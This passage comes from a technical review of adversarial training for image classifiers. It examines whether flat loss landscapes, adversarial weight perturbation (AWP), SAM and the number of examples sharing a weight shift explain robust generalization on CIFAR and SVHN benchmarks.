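Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, which applies normalization and rectifiers before each layer instead of after, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They plotted a slice of the loss around the weights every 20 epochs. Accuracy under attack on test images peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate. Until then, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was small and the curves were very flat. The curves then steepened as the gap widened towards 41 percentage points.

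The learning rate could cause both changes, since a lower rate lets training settle into sharper regions and fit the training images more closely. Two other schedules fit this explanation. The gap opened after about epoch 120 when the rate fell along a cosine curve, and only around epoch 175 when the rate rose until epoch 80 and then fell steadily to zero. The loss landscape also sharpened late under both schedules. On SVHN, however, accuracy under attack peaked and the landscape began to sharpen around epoch 10, about 90 epochs before the first cut in the learning rate. A falling learning rate is therefore not necessary for either change. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, in two other types of network and under L2 attacks.

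Wu describes the landscape as sharpening immediately after the gap starts to grow. If sharpness caused the gap, one would expect the sharpening to come first, but plots 20 epochs apart cannot establish the order.

They also compared plain adversarial training with four alternatives:

- early stopping;
- TRADES, which penalizes differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images;
- MART, which puts more emphasis on images that the network misclassifies;
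- RST, which adds unlabelled images and uses another model's predictions as their labels.

All four had smaller gaps and flatter landscapes than plain adversarial training, and the landscape was flatter when the gap was smaller. The early-stopped network had the flattest landscape and the smallest gap, but it did not have the highest accuracy on attacked test images, because its accuracy on training images was also low.

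That network is also consistent with the alternative explanation for the correlation, that fitting the training images more closely both sharpens the loss landscape and widens the gap.

### A random shift and a worst-case shift on the same network

For the measurement closest to Wu's central claim, they shifted the weights of an adversarially trained network, without training it further, and measured the adversarial loss. Random shifts had an obvious effect only at a relative size of 1, where the shift is as long as the weights. A worst-case shift of relative size 0.005 raised the loss much more than any of the random shifts, although it was only 1/200 as long as the largest.

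This difference is unsurprising in a space with so many dimensions. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, with typically only about 1/3,300 of its length along the gradient. A random shift of the same length as the weight vector therefore moves the weights along the gradient by roughly 0.0003 of that length, about 6% of the distance that the worst-case shift can cover. For the same reason, two networks can have identical loss curves along random directions but very different worst cases.

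The result supports step 4 of the argument, because after training on perturbed inputs, a small weight change could still greatly raise this network's average adversarial loss. But the result does not show that the change harms many examples. In a batch of 128, the average rises by 1 if every loss rises by 1, but also if ten losses rise by 12.8 and the other 118 stay the same. A rise that large is possible because cross-entropy reaches 12.8 when the network gives the correct label a probability of about three in a million.

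Wu and colleagues report only averages. To test the claim, one would measure the change in loss on each example under the shared weight shift, then report the median change and the share of examples whose loss falls. One could also compute the shift on one set of images and apply it to another, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with universal perturbations of the input. This would show whether the shift raises the loss on most of the new images, and so reflects a general weakness of the model, or only on the images used to compute it.

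### Sharpness across many models

Judging flatness by eye is unreliable, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, replaced the plots with two numbers. The first is the average rise in adversarial loss under a random weight shift:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f_{w+v}(x+d),y)\Big]-\max_{\|d\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f_w(x+d),y),$$

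averaged over examples. The second replaces the expectation over $v$ with a maximum. They call these average-case and worst-case flatness, although lower values mean a flatter landscape. In both, the limit on $v$ is relative to the size of each layer, and every shift of the weights comes with a new attack on the inputs.

They averaged the first measure over ten random shifts of relative size up to 0.5. For the second, they used a limit of 0.00075 and searched for the weight shift and the input shifts together. They took 20 gradient steps from each of ten starting points.

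The search found a separate worst shift for each batch of 128 test images, so worst-case flatness is m-sharpness of the adversarial loss with $m=128$. If the search had found exact maxima, using one shift for all 1,000 test images would have given a value no higher than this. The expected value of the random measure does not depend on the grouping, because random shifts are chosen independently of the images.

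Stutz and colleagues applied both measures to ResNet-18 networks they trained on CIFAR-10 with AWP, TRADES, MART, extra unlabelled images and many simpler techniques, each with different settings. They also measured published models from RobustBench. The table shows some of their networks at the end of training. Errors are percentages of attacked images, and the last two columns give the rise in adversarial loss.

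| Training | Test error | Training error | Random shift | Worst-case shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8 | 10.7 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 8.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| SiLU instead of rectifiers | 60.0 | 5.6 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 46.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 56.7 | 15.8 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Weight clipping | 56.5 | 39.0 | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| Label noise | 56.2 | 30.0 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
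| AWP | 54.3 | 43.1 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0 | 47.9 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 43.2 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

The first row confirms Wu's comparison of random and worst-case shifts. In the plain network, the worst-case shift was over 600 times shorter than the random one yet did about five times as much damage.

Stutz and colleagues found that, across all their models, adversarial loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with the random-shift measure (0.87 by rank) and 0.54 with the worst-case measure. When they measured random-shift flatness without attacking the inputs, the correlation dropped to 0.27, so it depends heavily on the new attacks. Within a single run of plain adversarial training, both measures rose with the test loss once robust overfitting began. The RobustBench models were both more robust and flatter than the group's own.

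The exceptions are considerable. Entropy-SGD, a training method that seeks out flat regions, produced the flattest network under random shifts, but nine of the 19 networks in the main table had lower error under attack than it did. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident, cut sharpness roughly in half but reduced error under attack by less than two points. Replacing the rectifiers with SiLU, a smooth alternative, lowered worst-case sharpness but raised average sharpness. Training with very small batches made a network more robust without making its loss landscape look flatter.

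The most relevant exception is AWP, which trains against worst-case weight shifts. It cut worst-case sharpness by more than half relative to plain adversarial training, but its network was still less flat under these shifts than those trained with TRADES, label noise or AutoAugment, which applies strong random alterations to the training images. AWP's network also looked particularly sharp in plots along worst-case directions. Its rank among the other methods suggests that its robustness does not come only from flatness in those directions.

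Stutz and colleagues took the weaker worst-case correlation as evidence against Wu's emphasis on worst-case shifts. Two details weaken that conclusion. The worst-case measure is noisy, falling from about 6.5 to 5.1 when they retrained the plain network. The result also depends on using loss instead of error. For the 19 networks in the main table, both measures have a rank correlation of 0.72 with test error under attack.

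Loss differs from error because it also depends on confidence. Giving ten classes equal probability yields a loss of 2.3, but the plain network reached a loss of around 4 on attacked test images because it was confidently wrong on many of them. Making the network less confident would lower its loss without correcting its mistakes. It can also make the loss landscape flatter, because smaller outputs usually change less when the weights move. Part of the 0.85 correlation could therefore reflect confidence alone, especially since flatness and loss were measured on the same test images. When Stutz and colleagues measured flatness on training images instead, it still predicted test loss, but less well.

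Results from the same 19 networks also support the explanation based on fit. Sharpness under random shifts correlates more strongly with training error under attack (rank correlation −0.87) than with test error (0.72). Most of the flat networks still misclassify 30% to 48% of attacked training images.

Early stopping removes much of the difference between the networks. Stutz and colleagues sorted them into good, average and poor groups by test error at the end of training, when the groups' mean errors were 54.3%, 58.7% and 61.0%. At each network's best epoch, the means were 53.6%, 56.0% and 54.4%, so the poor group had a lower error than the average one. Flatness at the end of training therefore largely indicates which networks have avoided robust overfitting. This helps explain AWP, but it is a narrower result than a general link between flatness and robustness.

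### Confidence and flatness in later work

More recent studies give reasons to doubt that the correlation holds in general. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) analyzed at large scale whether margin, smoothness and flatness measures track robust generalization in varied settings. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites its results on margin and smoothness to argue that a reliable measure has been hard to find.

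A formula for the last layer shows how strongly flatness can depend on confidence. Let $W$ be the weights of that layer, $\phi$ the features that enter it and $p_j$ the probability that the network gives to class $j$. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, measure the sharpness of the loss on one example as

$$\|W\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it assigns 99% probability to one class. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so the loss is equally flat for a wrong answer and a correct one made with the same confidence.

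During PGD attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, sharpness rose in the first few steps as the image approached the boundary between two classes. It then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing, because the network had become confident in the wrong class. Walter and colleagues call these flat regions, where the network's prediction is wrong, "uncanny valleys."

They also tested networks they had trained with input limits from 1/255 to 8/255, using an attack with a limit of 12/255. For networks with training limits below 4/255, the attack crossed the ridge into a flat region, while for those with limits above 5/255 it stayed in sharp regions. By this measure the most robust networks were the sharpest. This seems to contradict Stutz and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. The last-layer formula applies to one attacked image that stays fixed as the weights change,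 and a robust network is sharp by this formula because the attack has left its prediction uncertain instead of confidently wrong. Stutz's measures record how much the loss rises when the weights in all the layers change and the attack adapts.

In a later paper, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) changed flatness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant, which leaves every predicted label the same. If a two-class network gives one class a probability of 88% and $\|W\|\|\phi\|=1$, its sharpness is 0.21. Multiplying the weights by 10 reduces the sharpness to about 0.0000004, although every attack that changed the label before still changes it.

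When they flattened a network in this way, its loss rose more slowly under weak attacks. With the weights multiplied by 50, the loss stayed almost constant for much of the attack and then rose sharply. They conclude that flatness gives robustness only in a region around an image that is too small to prevent changes of label. Stutz's measures can be manipulated in the same way. The test of their scale invariance rescaled only layers followed by batch normalization, which cancels the change, whereas rescaling the last layer changes the network's confidence.

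The flat region also varied in size from image to image, and was larger where sharpness at the original image was lower. These differences make it plausible that much of the average effect on the loss of a weight shift shared by all examples comes from a minority of sharp examples, but they concern attacks on inputs and do not measure the effect of such a shift.

Walter and colleagues also used the last layer's sharpness to derive a bound on how much an input attack can raise the loss near a minimum. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that the proof fails because it does not distinguish the average loss from the loss on each example. At a minimum of the average, the gradients of the individual losses cancel, but each can still be large.

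Opazo's counterexample has three copies of the same input, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, so the average loss has zero slope while the loss on each copy has a nonzero slope. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 copy by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the guarantee allows.

The missing slope also matters in real networks. Opazo shifted the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in five CIFAR-10 networks by 0.1% of their length, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The median contribution of the slope was 10.6 times the curvature term in the guarantee, and the loss rose by more than that term for every image. The average loss can therefore be flat even when the loss on individual examples is steep.

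## Training experiments with perturbed inputs, weights or both

Training otherwise similar networks with and without a weight perturbation is a more direct test than measuring finished networks, because researchers choose what to perturb. Wu and colleagues found that adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) raised accuracy under attack on all three datasets they tried, and later groups confirmed and built on this result. But these experiments all compute the perturbation from many examples at once, so they do not test whether sharing it across examples matters.

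### One step of AWP

For each batch, AWP does the following.

1. It attacks the inputs with ten steps of PGD, using the current weights $w$.
2. It computes the gradient $g$ of the average loss on the attacked inputs with respect to the weights. In each layer $l$ it then takes one step uphill, of a length proportional to that layer's weights:
$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}.$$
3. It computes a second gradient at the shifted weights $w+v$, on the same attacked inputs.
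4. It removes the shift and applies the second gradient to the original weights: $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+v)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

This is the SAM update with attacked inputs and a separate limit for each layer.

The two-example linear classifier from the earlier proofs shows how the weight shift changes the update. Its weights are $(1,2)$, the inputs multiplied by their labels are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the input attack has size 0.1. The loss is logistic, and the weight shift is 10% of the length of $w$, far more than AWP uses, to make the effect visible. After the input attack, both margins are 1.78. The shared shift lowers the first to 1.38 but the second only to 1.71. The gradient at the shifted weights is 39% larger than in plain adversarial training for the first weight, and 3% larger for the second. AWP thus strengthens the update mainly for the example that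 the shared shift harms more.

Two NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Wu and colleagues expected AWP to double the computation needed for training, since it needs an extra gradient for every update. SAM does double it in ordinary training, where each update otherwise needs only one gradient. Adversarial training already computes eleven gradients per update, ten for the attack and one to update the weights, so a twelfth adds about 9%. Wu and colleagues reported an overhead of about 8%, and Li and Spratling (2023) measured 9% in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*.

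### The results in 2020

Wu and colleagues first compared plain adversarial training with AWP on a PreAct ResNet-18, attacking the test images with 20 steps of PGD. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over five runs. "Best" is the epoch with the highest accuracy under attack, and "last" is epoch 200.

| Dataset and attack | Training | Best, attacked | Last, attacked | Best, clean |
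|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel limit | Plain | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 |
| | AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit | Plain | 69.15 | 65.93 | 89.57 |
| | AWP | 72.69 | 72.08 | 90.18 |
| CIFAR-100, per-pixel limit | Plain | 27.22 | 20.82 | 56.33 |
| | AWP | 30.71 | 30.28 | 54.19 |
| SVHN, per-pixel limit | Plain | 53.36 | 44.49 | 92.18 |
| | AWP | 59.12 | 55.87 | 93.85 |

In the first comparison, AWP finishes 10.3 points ahead, but stopping plain adversarial training at its best epoch would recover 8.4 of those points. Most of AWP's advantage at the end of training therefore comes from protecting against robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. With both methods stopped at their best epochs, AWP leads by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on SVHN. Choosing the best epoch on the test images slightly inflates both methods' best-epoch results.

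For the per-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, AWP lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.6 points, more than it raised accuracy under attack. But it raised clean accuracy for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN. Adversarial training in general still lowers clean accuracy, as Bunzel confirmed by comparing robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture.

A defence that resists PGD may still fail against other attacks. AutoAttack is a harder test that combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them. On larger networks, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% when added to plain adversarial training, and from 53.08% to 56.17% when added to TRADES. These results put AWP first on the AutoAttack leaderboard in 2020, both with and without extra training data.

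The TRADES comparison is not perfectly controlled, because its baseline of 53.08% matches the leaderboard entry for the original TRADES model, which another group trained with a slightly smaller limit on the input shift. But Wu's group measured nearly the same improvement under PGD, 2.9 points, so this difference probably matters little. The smaller gain over plain adversarial training is less certain. Li and Spratling trained the same architecture without AWP and got 53.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points between runs. AWP's published result is only 0.6 points higher.

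### AWP and the best models in 2026

AWP no longer ranks near the top of RobustBench. In April 2026, its two CIFAR-10 entries were 33rd, with 60.04% robust accuracy using extra data, and 56th, with 56.17% without extra data. The top model reached 73.71%. The 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison came from a modified version of that model, but an attack tailored to the modification lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench places it second.

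Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the top model on 300 million synthetic images. Their recipe combines TRADES, label smoothing and a running average of the weights, but does not list AWP. They predicted from smaller runs that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much computing power and data researchers use. In a small study, they estimated that people would do about as well, because about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

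The top model scores 14 points higher than the better AWP entry, but its network is much larger and the AWP network had only 500,000 extra images, so the gap does not measure the value of weight perturbation. Extra data can make up for a smaller network. A PreAct ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images scores 58.50% on RobustBench, above the larger AWP network that had no extra data.

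AWP may also help less when there is more training data. Wu and colleagues gained 3.1 points by adding it to TRADES but only 0.5 by adding it to RST, which also trains on unlabelled images. In the RST comparison, Yu and colleagues found a loss of 0.6 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the margin between classes instead of cross-entropy. A smaller benefit would be expected if AWP helps mainly by preventing robust overfitting, because a network that sees hundreds of millions of different images has less opportunity to memorise any of them. The benefits of weight averaging and AWP may also overlap. When Li and Spratling added weight averaging to a method that already perturbs the weights, they gained 0.55 points in their default setting but saw no similar gain in their other CIFAR-10 settings.

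### What the controls exclude

AWP disturbs the weights, tends to shrink them, makes the training data harder to fit and flattens the loss landscape, all at the same time. Wu and colleagues ran several controls on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18. The next table gives some of the results as percentages of test images.

| Added to adversarial training | Best, attacked | Last, attacked | Best, clean |
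|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.95 | 48.76 | 82.77 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 51.60 | 47.37 | 81.05 |
| Cutout (blanks out part of each image) | 52.78 | 50.37 | 80.99 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 52.87 | 49.76 | 78.76 |
| AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 |

The AWP network has smaller weights than the plain one in its deeper layers, but this shrinkage alone is unlikely to explain AWP's effect. Direct penalties on the weights reduced robust overfitting but lowered the best accuracy under attack. However, the comparison includes only one strength of each penalty, the best that Rice and colleagues had found.

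**General regularization.** Cutout and mixup also make the training images harder to memorise. They helped at the end of training but barely changed results at the best epoch, so AWP does more than these two augmentations. But Stutz and colleagues found that a network trained with another form of data augmentation, AutoAugment, did about as well under attack as one trained with AWP.

Wu's group also replaced the worst-case weight shift with random ones, from 0.01% to 200% of the size of each layer's weights. Random shifts of up to 30% barely changed robustness, and those of 60% or more reduced it because the network could no longer fit the training data. A random shift of 100% made the loss landscape about as flat as AWP did with a shift of 0.5%, but without AWP's improvement in robustness. Disturbing the weights or flattening the landscape along random directions is therefore not enough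 to improve robustness.

Worst-case weight shifts are not always better than random ones. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to train networks that keep working when noise corrupts their weights, as can happen on low-power hardware. SAM beat training with random noise when the corruption was small but did poorly when it was large. This does not contradict Wu's result, because they tested noise in the weights rather than attacks on the inputs.

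Taking 5 or 10 gradient ascent steps on the weights instead of one made almost no difference. Each step was proportionally shorter, so the extra steps could improve the direction of the shift but not increase its size. Attacking the inputs again after shifting the weights, and then shifting the weights again, also helped little. AWP's shortcut of attacking the inputs only once therefore seems harmless in practice.

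The largest limit on the weight perturbation, $\gamma=0.02$, gave the flattest landscape and the smallest robust generalization gap, but accuracy under attack fell on both training and test images. This matches the drop that Yu and colleagues found with large perturbations. Flatness and a small gap are therefore not sufficient for robustness, even when AWP produces them. Limits from 0.001 to 0.005 were the most useful in Wu's experiments. The paper gives the limit for its headline result of 55.39% as 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another, so it is unclear which was used.

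The controls did not test whether it matters that examples in a batch share AWP's weight shift. A random shift also applies to the whole batch, and it failed, so sharing an arbitrary shift is not enough and the direction matters. But no control gave each example its own worst-case shift. AWP's gain over random noise could therefore come entirely from perturbing weights in a harmful direction, whether or not many examples share that direction.

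### Could AWP flatten the landscape by making the network worse?

One NeurIPS reviewer worried about how Wu and colleagues define flatness. They write the training objective as the adversarial loss plus the rise that the weight shift causes:

$$L(w)+\big[L(w+v)-L(w)\big].$$

Training could shrink the bracketed difference between $L(w+v)$ and $L(w)$ by raising $L(w)$ rather than lowering $L(w+v)$. The landscape would then look flatter only because the unperturbed network had got worse. The reviewer suggested penalizing the absolute or squared difference instead.

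Part of this objection fails because the two $L(w)$ terms in the objective cancel and leave only $L(w+v)$, so raising the unperturbed loss does not by itself lower the objective. Taking the absolute value of the difference would not help either, because the difference is never negative. A shift of zero is always allowed, so the worst perturbed loss is at least as high as the unperturbed loss.

But the objective does not penalize a higher unperturbed loss if the perturbed loss stays the same. Suppose that one network has an unperturbed loss of 1.0 and a perturbed loss of 1.5, while another has losses of 1.4 and 1.5. AWP's objective has the same value for both, although the second network is much flatter and does worse on its training data. The reviewer considered the concern minor because the plots show that AWP flattens the loss landscape, but the plots would look flat whether the perturbed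 loss had fallen or the unperturbed loss had risen.

Error rates are better evidence. Stutz and colleagues found that AWP narrowed the gap between training and test error under attack by 41 percentage points at the end of training. About 32 of those points came from more errors on the training images, and fewer than 9 from fewer errors on the test images. So the reviewer was right that much of the narrowing can come from a worse fit to the training data. The lower test error is still a real benefit, and a worse fit does not guarantee it.

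All four reviewers also complained about a lack of theory. The published paper contains the PAC-Bayes argument discussed earlier, which Wu's group evidently added in response.

### Perturbing only the weights

If weight and input perturbations protect against related dangers, training with SAM on clean images should still make a network somewhat harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues tested this on several datasets. The next table gives their CIFAR-100 results as percentages of test images. The attack is AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 32/255, a quarter of the usual L2 limit for these images.

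| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the Adam optimizer | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary, with stochastic gradient descent | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial training, per-pixel limit of 8/255 | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit of 128/255 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM's improvement over stochastic gradient descent is 14 points. Zhang's group emphasize a larger increase of 22 points, from 3.4% to 25.4%, but this compares SAM with the weaker of the two ordinary methods. In an earlier version of the work, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) compared SAM with stochastic gradient descent at the same attack size and found an increase similar to the smaller figure, from 21.2% to 36.2%.

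SAM's protection disappears quickly as the attack grows. With a per-pixel limit of 2/255, Wei and colleagues measured 6.5% accuracy for SAM and 1.7% for ordinary training, compared with 52.0% for a network trained on attacks of up to 4/255. Even very mild adversarial training protects better than SAM. A network that Zhang and colleagues trained on L2 attacks of only 16/255, half the size of the test attack, kept 57.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. It classified 74.3% of clean images correctly, 4.4 percentage points below SAM, which does not reduce clean accuracy.

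SAM's benefit also depends on the network. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 11.9 points for a PreAct ResNet-18 but by only 2.4 for a Wide ResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. SAM also made a text classifier harder to fool, reducing one attack's success rate from 22.7% to 17.1%. However, standard SAM did slightly worse than stochastic gradient descent on images with ordinary corruptions such as fog and noise. The individual figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives both 47.8% and 57.8% for the same SAM setting on CIFAR-10.

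Zhang's CIFAR-10 results cover training with perturbed inputs, perturbed weights, both and neither. The percentages below are accuracies under the same small attack, with clean accuracy in brackets. Adversarial training and AWP both used an L2 limit of 128/255.

| | Clean training inputs | Attacked training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights not perturbed** | 31.7 (94.5) | 84.8 (89.2) |
| **Weights perturbed** | 51.8 (94.7) | 86.3 (89.7) |

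Perturbing the weights adds 20.1 points to accuracy under attack when training uses clean inputs, but only 1.5 when training also attacks the inputs. This difference suggests that the two perturbations protect against some of the same weaknesses, but it exaggerates the overlap because adversarial training alone had little room to improve. Its accuracy under attack was already within 4.4 points of its clean accuracy, which is roughly the upper limit. Stronger attacks leave more room, and against them AWP gained 2 to 3 points in most of Wu's comparisons.

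### Choosing which examples drive the shift

AWP averages the gradients of all images in a batch, which gives more influence to images that the attacked network gets badly wrong than to those it still classifies easily. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that label. All else being equal, an image with $p=0.1$ has nine times as much influence on the weight shift as one with $p=0.9$.

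Yu and colleagues sorted the attacked training images by loss and used only those within one range of losses to determine the weight perturbation. Using low-loss images was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, whereas using high-loss images did not prevent it and made the network less robust.

They turned this into a method called robust weight perturbation, which computes the shift only from images whose loss is below a threshold and takes up to ten steps. An image whose loss passes the threshold after one step is left out of the next, so later steps concentrate on images still below it. This probably explains why extra steps, up to about seven, helped this method but not AWP. The best threshold on CIFAR-10 was a loss of 1.7, at which the attacked network gives the correct label a probability of 18%, about twice the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

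On a Wide ResNet, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 58.57% with AWP to 62.87% with robust weight perturbation. Most of that improvement is specific to PGD. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy rose from 55.78% to 56.62%, and the AutoAttack results that Li and Spratling list differ by only 0.6 points. The threshold affects both which images determine the weight perturbation and when the weights are perturbed. Early in training, most losses exceed the threshold, so the method hardly perturbs the weights until the network has begun to fit the data. Some of the benefit could come from this delay.

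Li and Spratling define an image's vulnerability as the rise in loss that an input attack causes, and found that adversarial training distributes it unevenly. The attack raised the loss by at least 1 for 12% of the training images and did not raise it at all for another 12%. About 14% kept their predicted label however far the researchers pushed them in the attack's direction, even after they had become unrecognisable to people.

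AWP reduced the share of highly vulnerable images from 12.4% to 5.5%, so its benefit extends beyond images that were already easy. Li and Spratling measured this by attacking the inputs, so the result does not show how many images a shared weight shift harms.

Their own method, ISEAT, keeps AWP's shared shift $v$, which it computes from the whole batch, and adds a penalty for each example:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\frac{k_i}{m}\Big)\,\big\|f_{w+v}(x_i+d_i)-f_w(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

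$f$ stands for the scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities, $m$ is the batch size, and $k_i$ is the example's rank in vulnerability, starting from 0 for the most vulnerable. The penalty discourages the scores from changing when the inputs and weights are both perturbed, most strongly for vulnerable images. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 without extra data. Li and Spratling took the figures for AWP and robust weight perturbation from published work.

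| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.90 | 53.42 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 54.04 |
| Robust weight perturbation | 86.86 | 54.61 |
| ISEAT | 86.02 | 56.54 |

The emphasis on vulnerable images accounts for little of ISEAT's lead. When Li and Spratling applied the same penalty equally to all images in a separate set of runs, they got 56.20%, compared with 56.46% for the ranked version. Smoothing the response to both inputs and weights mattered more. Starting from a network that had already completed adversarial training, 40 further epochs with input smoothing alone added 1.1 points, weight perturbation alone added 1.8, and both together added 3.0. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that their benefits overlap little here. Li and Spratling did not report 40 further epochs of plain adversarial training, so some of each gain could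 come from the extra training.

Yu's group computed the weight shift from easy images, while Li and Spratling computed it from all images and then protected the vulnerable ones more. Both methods beat AWP, so the results do not show that one type of image should always get priority. Both still apply a single shift to the whole batch.

### Later variants

More recent work uses AWP as a component. *SAFE* (2026) trains brain-computer interfaces without collecting users' recordings in one place. Each participant's device adversarially perturbs its own inputs and its copy of the weights before contributing to the common model. Examples on the same device therefore share a weight perturbation, but this grouping results from the privacy requirement rather than a view about the best group size.

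*GRAPE* (2026) treats AWP and ISEAT as ways of stabilising a network of fixed size. It borrows the idea of local stability but also adds hidden units, and therefore new weights, during training.

Some problems in weight space can be addressed without a worst-case shift. To save time, some researchers train on single-step attacks, but this training can suddenly fail and leave the network defenceless against stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) traces this failure to a drift in the weights that barely affects the training loss, and proposes a guard that monitors training for signs of failure. About half the runs on CIFAR-10 failed without the guard, while all four runs with it succeeded and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, if each run had a 50% chance of failing, all four would still succeed about 6% of the time.

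## Training experiments with shared or per-example weight perturbations

Several research groups have trained with SAM while varying $m$, the number of examples that share each weight perturbation. Smaller values of $m$ usually gave lower test error, and a single perturbation for the whole dataset brought little or no benefit.

### Results for different group sizes

Foret and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with a range of group sizes and radii, and smaller groups tended to give lower test error. On two public tasks from a 2020 competition, m-sharpness predicted the gap between training and test performance better when $m$ was smaller. Their main CIFAR results for SAM also depended on small groups, which came from splitting each batch over eight processors that computed separate shifts. They advised other users to split batches the same way.

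*Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* reports results for SAM and its unnormalized version, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 128.

| Examples sharing a shift | Test accuracy, SAM (%) | Test accuracy, unnormalized (%) | Seconds per epoch, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80.72 | 80.66 | 175 |
| 16 | 80.47 | 80.46 | 92 |
| 32 | 80.02 | 80.02 | 50 |
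| 64 | 79.35 | 79.16 | 26 |
| 128 | 78.90 | 78.94 | 14 |
| Whole dataset | 78.15 | 78.63 | – |

Ordinary training reached 78.91%, with twice as many epochs to compensate for SAM's extra gradient. Compared with this, SAM was 1.8 points more accurate with groups of 8, no more accurate with one shift per batch, and 0.8 points less accurate with one shift for the whole dataset. In the same paper, a shared shift helped larger networks. One shift per batch of 128 raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy from 81.55% to 83.25%.

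Making groups smaller can eventually stop improving accuracy. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Deep Neural Network Generalization Using m-Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, divided batches of 512 into groups of 16. Their $m$ is the number of groups, so a larger $m$ means smaller groups. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 scored 80.7% with ordinary training, 81.5% with one shift per batch and 83.4% with groups of 16. Groups of 8 did worse or barely better than groups of 16.

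Behdin and his co-authors suggest that a very small group gives a poor estimate of the shift for the batch. The radius $r$ could also be a cause, because they chose it for one shift per batch and kept it for every group size. The same $r$ allows a stronger perturbation in smaller groups.

Small groups also take longer to process. The number of gradients per example stays the same, but a processor handles the groups one after another instead of all at once. Groups of 8 made SAM 13 times slower on the ResNet-18. The slowdown is smaller for networks large enough to use the processor's full capacity even with small groups. With groups of 16, Behdin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2.2 times for a ResNet-50, 1.3 for a Wide ResNet and 1.2 for a vision transformer.

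### Shifts that do not depend on the current batch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared four kinds of training with batches of 128: no weight shift, a random shift, a shift computed from the current batch, and a "dataset-wide" shift. Only the shift computed from the current batch clearly improved accuracy, both for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100.

However, they approximated the dataset-wide shift with a second batch of 128 images, because computing a gradient over all 50,000 training images before every update would take too long. This shift contains as much sampling noise as the usual one, but the noise comes from images that aren't used in the update. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the shift must target the images in the update more strongly than the claim that 128 is a better group size than 50,000.

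*Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) separates the gradient of a batch into the gradient for the whole dataset and a remainder specific to the batch. Shifting the weights along only the remainder improved generalization over standard SAM, but using only the dataset gradient made it much worse. The paper attributes this to the remainder having less effect on examples outside the batch. This nearly reverses Wu's reasoning, because the perturbation became more useful when it did less harm to other examples.

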